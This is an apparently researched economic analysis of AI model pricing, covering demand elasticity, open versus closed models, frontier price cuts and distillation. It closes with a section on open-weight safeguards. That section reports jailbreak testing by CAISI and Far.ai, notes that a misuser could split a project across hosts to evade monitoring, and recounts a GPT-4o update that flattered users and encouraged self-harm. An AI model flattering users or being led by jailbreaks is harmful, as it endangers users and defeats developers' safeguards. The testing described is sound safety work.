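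But each point is a different model, and the models differ in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and processed about 50% more tokens. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost a third as much as Gemini and processed less than a thousandth as many tokens. Google could not have gained customers by raising Gemini's price. Claude had more users because many people thought it was better, which also let Anthropic charge more.

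Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that use really follows

log(use) = constant − elasticity × log(price) + b × quality,

where b is the effect of quality on use. A line fitted to price alone has a slope of −elasticity + b × d, where d is the amount by which quality rises with the logarithm of price. If the true elasticity is 1 and b × d is 0.94, the slope is −0.06. Customers could therefore be quite sensitive to price even though the line is almost flat. Aubakirova and colleagues did not try to establish cause and effect, although they did describe demand as relatively inelastic.

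Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, dealt with quality by comparing hosts that sell the same model. They had to use open-weight models, because hosts charge almost identical prices for any given closed model. Each of their 32,539 observations covers one host's sales of one model on one day. They estimated elasticity in three ways:

| Comparison | Elasticity | Standard error |
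|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Changes in a host's price relative to other hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

All three estimates account for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. The third also accounts for anything that affects demand for a model on a particular day, such as a good review, and for lasting differences between hosts, such as reliability. The rise from 0.55 to 1.08 suggests that differences in quality between models had hidden about half of the response to price.

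The estimated elasticity of 1.11 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.54, so it does not show whether elasticity is above one. A 90% price cut would increase use fivefold at the bottom of that range, halving spending, and 35-fold at the top, more than tripling it. Demirer and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter's software considers price when it chooses a host for customers who have no preference. Some of the response may therefore come from the software.

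The elasticity for a single host also overstates the response of the whole market. If ten hosts each sold 100 billion tokens a day of the same model and one cut its price by 10%, an elasticity of 1.11 would raise that host's sales to about 112 billion. If the extra 12 billion came entirely from customers of the other nine hosts, total use would not change. If all ten hosts made the same cut, customers would have no reason to switch hosts, and any increase would have to come from new use. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that cheaper tokens were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

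The two results are compatible. Differences in quality make the first estimate too low as a measure of how the whole market responds to price, and switching between hosts makes the second too high. The short-run figure for the market probably lies between them, but that range is wide. The long-run response may be larger, because companies take time to find new uses for AI and reorganise their work around them.

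Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis revised the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* as *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2026). Its abstract does not list elasticity among the main findings, and the 2025 version had called the estimates preliminary. According to passages from the article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, companies used falling prices to buy better models. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable. Token counts don't capture this kind of gain, since a company that moves to a better model at the same price may use no more tokens than before.

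The article also gives a reason why use responds slowly to lower prices outside software. According to the passage quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to redesign its procedures, get regulatory clearance and retrain its staff. Cheaper tokens do little to reduce those costs.

### Why customers passed over cheaper models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less in 2025 than closed models with the same benchmark scores, after adjusting for differences such as model age and developer. Yet most tokens went to closed models. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Aubakirova and colleagues, using OpenRouter's own records, put the share at about a third in late 2025.

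Like Nagle and Yue, Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences between models. Customers may also value open models less because of their reputation, privacy concerns or weaker support. Differences in ability probably matter most to programmers, who chose more capable models than other users. The models used for programming scored an average of 0.51 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation.

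A programmer's time also costs far more than tokens. Jon Gordner, who runs a start-up that makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told Michigan Public (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026) that saving a few dollars wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. In the first section's imaginary session, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.60 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, seven extra minutes of corrections would cost more than the saving.

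Habit also affects how customers respond to a lower price. In the Microsoft records that Demirer and colleagues used alongside the OpenRouter data, more than half of business customers used only one model in any given month. Most of those that used several still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher proportion than among those who started later. They think early users built their work around the first model that could do it and then had little reason to switch.

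List prices can also exaggerate what a customer would save by switching. Gordner said that Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens at a huge discount through monthly subscriptions. Someone on a flat fee who stays within its limits pays nothing more for another session, so even a cheap open model would be an added expense.

### A cheap closed model

The fall in open models' share after August 2025 had a lot to do with Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and inexpensive closed model for programming that xAI released late that month. Roo Code, a popular coding program, offered it free, and xAI made similar arrangements with other coding apps. Within a week it had a large share of OpenRouter's tokens. xAI was the largest developer on the platform from September to November, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), and then dropped out of the top five.

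Grok, a cheap closed model, took share from open models, which suggests that many users of cheap models wanted a low price and did not mind whether they could download the weights. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, another cheap closed model, also grew rapidly after its release in February 2025.

Grok's rise did not necessarily reduce use of open models, because a share can fall while use stays the same. If open models process 45 of 100 tokens and closed models then add 80 more, the open share drops to 25% even though open models still process 45 tokens. Demirer and colleagues compared use of the leading models in the 20 days before and after Grok's release, found no visible change in their trends, and concluded that Grok had expanded the market. By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose.

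This suggests that very low prices create new use. But Grok was also new, fast and heavily promoted, and any of these could have attracted users. OpenRouter's figures also can't show whether the new users had previously bought tokens elsewhere. If they had, Grok increased use of OpenRouter more than total use of AI.

Kimi K3, by contrast, is an open-weight model that is not cheap. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes traffic through a gateway that Vercel, a web hosting company, runs to pass requests from customers' applications to AI developers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gained a meaningful share of that traffic in July 2026 at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. Their developers accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending. Customers will evidently pay more for an open-weight model that can do demanding work,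 as they do for a closed one.

### Tokens and revenue in 2026

OpenRouter's weekly token volume grew about 35-fold in the year to late November 2026. The platform processed 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November, including 100 trillion through one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). A year earlier the weekly total had been 7.18 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

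The same reports contain a misleading comparison. etnet puts Chinese models at 166 trillion tokens that week and American ones at 14 trillion, a ratio of almost 12 to 1, but these totals cover only the nine most used models. The remaining 72 trillion tokens went to models outside the list, and if all of those models were American, the ratio would be about 2 to 1. Chinese models clearly led, with at least 66% of all tokens, but the size of their lead can't be determined from these figures. Also, not all Chinese models are open-weight.

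Token counts also grow faster than the amount of work done, because agents use far more tokens than chats do. On Vercel's gateway, the average request to Kimi K3 in its first weeks contained about 12 times as many tokens as the average request to K2.5.

Shares of spending look very different from shares of tokens:

| Platform and date | Developers | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
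| OpenRouter, reported August 2026 | Anthropic | 12% | About half |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight developers | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight developers | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic | 30% | 65% |

The OpenRouter figures come from Fortune (2026), and the June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The split between usage and spending was even wider in coding. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending.

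By a rough calculation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned about half as much on OpenRouter in a week as Claude Opus 5.5, with about 15 times the traffic. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that Flash sold there for an average of about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens, after caching and competition between more than 40 hosts. If output made up 1.5% of the tokens, as in the imaginary coding session, Flash's 100 trillion tokens brought in about $1.9 million for the week. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion tokens, which would have brought in about $3.9 million with the same mix and 97.2% of the input cached.

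Vercel's figures have their own biases. Its open-weight shares count only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which leaves out Qwen and any open-weight model rented from another host. Vercel also values all traffic at list prices, so it misses private discounts. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they can switch more easily than most. Open models' share can also rise quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), which uses Vercel data, reports a record share of 62% for a single day, 22 August.

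OpenRouter covers only about 2% of AI use worldwide, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, who have the technical skill to try unfamiliar models. Its figures don't include a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or anyone using ChatGPT.

### What companies pay for

Records of company payments show much less use of open models. Ramp, which helps American businesses manage their spending, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms that serve many models, including open-weight ones. Ramp uses this figure to estimate the use of open models, but thinks the real share is probably lower because the platforms also sell access to closed models.

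It could also be higher, because a company that rents an open-weight model from its usual cloud provider, or runs one on its own machines, may have no separate payment for Ramp to detect. SlashData's much higher figure of 79% covers individual developers, including those who were only experimenting, whereas Ramp counts paying businesses of every kind.

Businesses that use these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June 2026, about 23 times as much as the median AI customer, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp infers that cheaper models may let companies do more with AI instead of spending less. But companies with large AI bills also have the most reason to look for cheap models, so heavy spending may have come first. Either way, the figures are weak evidence that low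 prices have brought in businesses that previously couldn't afford AI.

Much of the move to cheaper models on Ramp's platform has been within families of closed models. Ramp reports that GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet models, which cost less than their developers' best models, drove recent growth in use. Some businesses made cheaper models the default for all staff.

Spending on AI by businesses as a whole was still rising. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026), companies reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. This average is much higher than Ramp's median of about $11 per employee a month because it gives more weight to large employers and covers all kinds of AI investment. The 2026 figure is a plan made in the spring, before Ramp's prices had fallen far.

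LPL Research's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* notes that payment data miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. For open-weight models, the largest gap in the data is self-hosting, which neither OpenRouter nor Vercel counts. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve thousands of people or sit unused. Open models' share of all AI use is therefore unknown, and the published figures probably miss more open-model use among large organisations with their own hardware.

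### Free offers and price changes

None of these studies randomised prices. A good experiment would give some customers a discount on every model for several months and compare their total use, on all platforms, with that of customers who paid full price. Demirer and colleagues say they would have liked to study competition between models by giving randomly chosen users access to a new one, but they had no such experiment. Most of the evidence on free offers and price changes comes from episodes in which several things changed at once.

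Hosts' daily price changes come closest to a natural experiment, but they are better evidence of switching than of new use. They also provide no evidence about demand for closed models, whose prices rarely change. In 2025, weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models and 0.9% for closed ones.

Free access to Grok Code Fast 1 coincided with a surge in use. Later that year, xAI also gave its models away through some consumer apps. Until then, programming had often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens on OpenRouter, but in late November other uses, including role-play, increased. Aubakirova and colleagues think the free offer brought in people who weren't developers. This is the clearest sign in the data of free access attracting a different kind of user, though the only evidence for the link is that the offer and the change in use happened at about the same time.

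Free offers do not explain the later growth of Chinese models. Journal du Net calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic over the year to August 2026.

A price increase provides another weak test. DeepSeek raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August 2026, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Use of V4.1 Flash still rose by 60% in one week in October, which an analyst quoted in the article takes as a sign of the models' quality. But OpenRouter's total traffic was also growing, and other hosts could set their own prices for DeepSeek's open-weight models, so the episode cannot show how many more tokens people would have used at the old price.

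Changes in use can partly cause a fall in the average price per token, as Vercel's figures for July 2026 show. The average fell by 13.6% because customers sent more of their work to cheap models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano. The prices of individual models hardly changed, and the average would have been almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Use rose by 59%, so comparing the two changes would give a misleading elasticity of about 3.

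Ramp's data for August 2026 suggest the opposite. The effective price per million tokens had fallen by 41% since March, to $0.68, and monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of businesses fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Spending would fall along with prices if the elasticity were below one. However, many engineers take holidays in August, and the top 1% is a small group. Ramp had also just revised July's spending figure upwards by about 8%, almost as much as the reported fall.

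The end of subscription discounts may provide a better test of how price affects use. Gordner expects Anthropic and OpenAI to end theirs at some point, and said it would then make much more sense for the company to evaluate Chinese and open-source models.

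## How frontier developers have responded to cheaper rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded to cheaper rivals mainly by cutting the prices of models below the top of their ranges. However, OpenAI's best model now costs several times as much as its best model of late 2025, and Anthropic has added a line above Opus that launched at twice Opus's price. It is hard to tell how much Chinese competition contributed to the cuts, because the American companies also compete with each other and their own costs have fallen.

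### What economics predicts

A customer will pay extra for a better model only up to the extra value it provides. Suppose a frontier model saves a company $20 of labour on a routine task, and a new rival saves it $18 and costs $0.20. The rival leaves the company $17.80 better off, so the frontier developer can now charge at most $2.20, down from almost $20. The rival's price doesn't limit what the developer can charge for hard tasks that the rival can't do.

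When a cheaper rival appears, a developer that sells one model at one price must either cut the price and earn less on hard tasks, or keep it and lose routine work to the rival. It can avoid this choice by selling a cheap model alongside an expensive one, which economists call versioning. It can also move to higher-end work that the rival cannot do, or compete on speed, privacy and trust. A developer that already sells everything its chips can produce gains nothing from a price cut.

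The pressure also depends on which rival a customer considers. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz calculated that the cheapest leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the median one only about 15% less. GPT-5.2 was seven months old by then and cheaper than its successors. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $7.50 per million tokens at Tunguz's mix of nine input tokens to one output token, about three times as much as the median open-weight model.

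### OpenAI's cheaper tiers

In early 2025 DeepSeek began selling R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, for $0.55 per million input tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, a comparable model. That April, OpenAI introduced Flex, which halved the price for customers who accepted slower and less dependable service. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 中 딥시크·구글 움직임에 속 타는 오픈AI?* interprets Flex as a response to DeepSeek and Google. Under Flex, o4-mini cost $0.55 for input and $2.20 for output, within a cent of R1's prices. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI also halved the price of the much more expensive o3.

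Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash the same week, at $0.15 for input. Output cost $0.60 without reasoning and $3.50 with it, and customers could limit how much reasoning they paid for. In July 2026 Google added two more cheap models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026).

OpenAI made its largest cuts that summer. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported on 15 July that the company was considering a 75% price cut for its flagship, Sol. Two weeks later OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, Luna, by 80% but left Sol's price unchanged. On 21 August, Sol's price fell by 20% for input and a third for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this cut as a promotion.

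The table shows the price of the newest model in each of OpenAI's lines, for input and output.

| Date in 2026 | Astra | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | – | $5 / $30 | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $6 |
| 30 July | – | $5 / $30 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | – | $4 / $20 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| November | $8 / $40 | $2 / $10 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Within five months, input prices fell by 60% for Sol and Terra and by 90% for Luna. Willison (2026) quotes the June prices, and the July prices come from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The November row comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, with the Terra and Luna prices calculated by doubling their half-price Flex rates.

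GPT-6 Luna's list prices are below the $0.15 and $0.60 that DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash off-peak, but DeepSeek charges less for cached input, $0.003 against OpenAI's $0.01. If 80% of the input came from the cache, the first section's hypothetical coding session would cost $0.14 with Luna and $0.17 with Flash. At the 97.2% share that DeepSeek reported, it would cost $0.08 with Luna and $0.06 with Flash. A customer who wants the lowest price therefore no longer has to choose an open-weight model, though the two models may differ in quality or token use.

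OpenAI encourages customers to combine its tiers, using Sol to plan a change to a program, then Luna to write the code and run the tests. Customers who do this send OpenAI the routine steps that might otherwise have gone to DeepSeek.

### Moving upmarket

The price of OpenAI's most expensive standard model, excluding the "Pro" versions, rose sharply over the same period. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output, according to ScriptByAI. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 cost twice as much on both, according to gentic.news' *LLM API Pricing 2026*. GPT-6 Astra then cost $10 and $50, which meant the input price had risen almost sixfold in less than a year. OpenAI later cut the input price by a fifth with GPT-6.2 Astra.

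OpenAI defended Astra's price by saying that it finishes work with fewer tokens and retries, which lowers the cost per task. If so, the sixfold price rise overstates how much more customers pay per task. The price of older capabilities fell at the same time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, two months after GPT-5.5 came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic also charge more for speed. Each offers a fast mode that runs its top model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI sells a still faster service for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, and that price will rise to six times the standard rate in March 2027. Customers who can wait eight hours pay 40% less than the standard rate.

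### Anthropic's discounts on cached text

Anthropic changed its headline prices later and by less. Its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 at $5 and $25, so customers got better models at the same price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token, on many tasks. Sonnet 5, the middle-tier model, came out at $2 and $10, a third less than Sonnet 4.6.

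The Fable line kept its base price of $10 and $50 until November, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the price of cached input. Coding agents benefit from this cut because they resend the same text at every step. With 97.2% of the input cached, the imaginary session would have cost $8.01 with Fable 5 and $5.09 with Fable 5.1. With Fable 5.2, priced at $8 and $40, it costs $4.07. The cost of this session has therefore fallen by about half since the summer, compared with a 20% fall in the base price.

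OpenAI also cut the price of cached input for its top model, from $1 with GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This was a 60% cut, compared with 20% for new input. Studies that track only the published input price would miss most of this competition.

Limited computing capacity may explain why Anthropic was slower to cut prices. Alderson, a software developer who writes about AI costs, argued in August that OpenAI could afford deep price cuts because it had spare computing power, whereas Anthropic was warning customers that capacity might be tight. Alderson also cites a Financial Times report that Fable 5's price was deterring users. A company short of computing power has little reason to seek more customers overall, but it may still lower the price of a model that few people are using. This is consistent with Anthropic's later decision to cut Fable's price.

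Anthropic is also trying to remove one reason to run an open-weight model privately. By default, it keeps customers' code for safety monitoring, which some companies will not allow. It is preparing a service that would run the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own systems, so Anthropic would not need to keep the data. OpenAI charges 10% extra to process data in a chosen region and sells a version of Astra configured for lawyers.

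### What prompted the cuts

OpenAI attributed July's price cuts to greater efficiency and did not give competition as a reason. It said that Sol had rewritten low-level software, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and had run experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and apply equally to Luna, together they save about 30%, which covers Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80%. The rest of Luna's cut must have come from other savings, a lower profit margin or a launch price that was too high.

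The timing is better evidence of competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that developers often wait months before cutting a model's price, while OpenAI did so after three weeks. Kimi K3 was released during those three weeks. Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*, names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a source of pressure, along with businesses' alarm at their AI bills. But both reports also describe the cuts as a move against Anthropic, and this evidence can't show how much of the effect came from Anthropic and how much from the Chinese developers.

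### Studies of price history

Two academic papers from March 2026 measure how prices fell before these cuts. They appear to conflict because one tracks the price per token within a class of models, while the other tracks the cost of reaching a given score.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. For each tier Du fitted a curve of the form

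price = starting price × e^(−λt),

where t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The time in which the price halves is ln 2 / λ.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Du concludes that prices in the cheaper tiers fall faster than the pace of Moore's law, while flagship prices follow no steady trend. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

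Defining tiers by price can hide cuts to flagship prices. If a model must cost more than $5 to count as a flagship, a developer that cuts its best model's price to $5 or less removes it from the tier instead of lowering the tier's trend. Opus 4.5, at exactly $5, would no longer qualify, although Du lists an earlier Opus at $15. Du also applies the boundaries inconsistently, using GPT-4 as an example of a flagship but starting the series that illustrates the middle tier with GPT-4's price of $30. Even the half-lives for the cheaper tiers are rough, because so much variation is left unexplained.

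Du also finds that the trend changed in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 appeared at $0.14 and OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price. Du calls this a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven declines. However, Du tested many possible dates and chose the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence. Both releases also came in the same month, so their effects can't be separated by date.

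Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid tiers by asking what it costs to reach a given benchmark score. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price at which any host sold them, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main estimates cover models that were the best available for their cost. They estimated the yearly fall in cost with the score held constant:

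| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result, the most relevant one here, is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. It also uses recent cached rates, because Gundlach and colleagues had no record of past ones.

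They found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. A company can therefore save a lot by accepting last year's performance, but it pays more each year if it always wants the best model. OpenAI's 2026 price list follows this pattern.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the fall in prices came from competition. Hosts of open-weight models have little room to charge more than their costs, so a faster fall among all models than among open ones suggests that closed developers are accepting lower margins. In science the two rates were close (5.3 and 4.6), but in mathematics the rate for all models was 2.5 times as high (11.7 against 4.7). The confidence intervals overlap, so lower margins may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. In either case, better hardware and software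 account for most of the decline.

Developers of closed models have usually passed savings on to customers by releasing new models rather than by cutting the prices of existing ones. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Hosts changed the prices of open models much more often. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose price had changed. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2026, when it cut the prices of three GPT-5.6 models within two months of their launch.

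### Distillation as a way to catch up

A developer behind the frontier can compete on price partly because some of its research costs little. To teach a model to fix bugs, a developer needs many examples of good fixes. It can pay programmers to write them, have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts, or buy answers from a stronger model and train on those, which is called distillation.

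At November's list prices, and assuming 80% caching, 100,000 sessions like the imaginary one would cost about $940,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Du estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost $340 million. The follower must still train its own base model, but it can skip much of the expensive search for good solutions. Price cuts also help the follower, since the same sessions would have cost $1.42 million with Fable 5.

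Distillation is also routine. Demirer and colleagues describe distilled models as an ordinary part of the market, and a developer may use its own large model to train a smaller one. The dispute, which the two House committees have taken up, is about distilling another developer's model without permission.

Anthropic has responded by restricting its product. Fable 5 does not answer prompts related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*. This can stop obvious attempts, but a request to fix a bug looks the same whether the customer wants the fix or an example for training another model, so catching less obvious attempts depends on monitoring accounts.

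Distillation probably does not explain all of the Chinese developers' progress. Training on another model's answers does not give a developer an efficient design or the means to run it at low cost. Du estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, and attributes the difference to DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. The comparison overstates the saving because the two models differ in ability, but the design is DeepSeek's own work. Tunguz notes that Moonshot has also released a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.

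How much each factor contributed remains unknown. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the cost of achieving a given score about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware, but they count distillation among those methods.

### Whether low prices will last

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. With that much demand, it could raise its prices and still sell everything it can produce. Moonshot had already priced K3 at $3 and $15, and 凤凰网 pointed out that K3 cost more than GPT-5.6 Terra after OpenAI's July price cuts.

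Moonshot then launched K3.1 Pro in October at $2 and $10, the same prices as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. In the middle of the market, Chinese open-weight models no longer had lower list prices. The remaining large discounts are mostly on small models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and DeepSeek raised its flagship prices in August.

Chip costs could push prices up further. Alderson cites investor Gavin Baker's prediction that companies renting chips for about $2 an hour under old contracts will pay around $4 when they renew. Hosts of open-weight models would have to pass on much of the increase because competition keeps their margins thin. But if better methods keep cutting the cost of reaching a given score threefold a year, those gains would offset a doubling of chip costs in about eight months.

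Some low prices depend on other sources of income. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, but only $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it train on their data. Investors may become less patient with thin margins. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public, and analysts told Reuters that price cuts could strain their finances before then.

### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

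A developer that lacks the chips to serve everyone loses less than it might seem by giving its model away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Krywko that releasing K3's weights would let Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies had paid for. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and access to its own service. Chan thinks American export controls on advanced chips make this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, though they don't fully explain it.

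By the same reasoning, a developer that obtains enough chips loses more when a customer goes to another host. It could then charge hosts for a licence, delay releasing the weights or keep its best model closed. Moonshot's licence terms and 12-day delay for K3.1 Pro fit this explanation, as does Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship. Safety concerns and China's proposed export limits may also have played a part.

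American companies have released more open-weight models as Chinese ones have spread. OpenAI and Google offer some but keep their most capable models closed. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Inkling came out a day or two before Moonshot unveiled K3, so it could only have been a reply to earlier Chinese models, though Axios presents it as part of an American fightback. That week, SpaceXAI published Grok Build, the software that runs its coding agent, which does not include model weights.

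Nvidia has a more dependable reason to keep releasing its Nemotron models. It expects people who customise and run open-weight models to buy more of its chips and software, whichever company hosts the models.

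## Which safeguards remain once weights are released

Of the four layers of safeguard, only the refusals trained into a model remain when its developer releases the weights. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use the other three, which are filters, account monitoring and withdrawal of access. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which users may find harder to reverse than a refusal.

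### One model served in three ways

| Safeguard | Rented from the developer | Rented from another host | Run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work as shipped | Work as shipped, unless the host offers an altered version | The user can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer decides | The host decides | The user decides |
| Account monitoring | The developer sees its own customers | The host sees its own customers | None |
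| Withdrawal of access | The developer can suspend a customer or retire the model | The host can suspend a customer, who can try another host | Impossible |
| Gaps in training data | Remain, though users can supply missing information | The same | The same, and the user can also retrain the model |

A programmer who moves from Moonshot's own service to another host gets the same refusals, because the weights are the same, but Moonshot's filters and record-keeping no longer apply. Screening requests takes staff and computing power, so hosts that compete on price have some reason to do less of it. More than 40 hosts sell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, and each sees only what its own customers do. A misuser who divides a project among several hosts may give none of them enough evidence to recognise the misuse.

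Developers can publish filters as well as models. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A small host, or a business that wants to protect its customer-service agent, can use such a filter instead of building one. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running a model privately can switch off its filter.

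Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the loss of the last layer of protection, the developer's ability to roll back a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

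A closed model can have all four layers and still be easy to abuse. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a safety non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But both companies can still repair their models.

### What released models refuse

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is the most detailed public test of safeguards. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user would, so Z.ai's own service may be stricter. The American models in the comparison had all the safeguards ordinary customers encounter.

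CAISI first sent each model 30 clearly malicious or unauthorised requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 published jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. DeepSeek R1 had done far worse in the earlier test by NIST, of which CAISI is part.

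CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model works as an agent and tries to build an exploit. It counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks included no stated criminal purpose, and security researchers do the same work legitimately. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request lacks openly malicious wording. Criminals can leave out their purpose, so this second result is a better guide to how GLM-5.2 would respond to them.

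In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much they would help someone planning harm.

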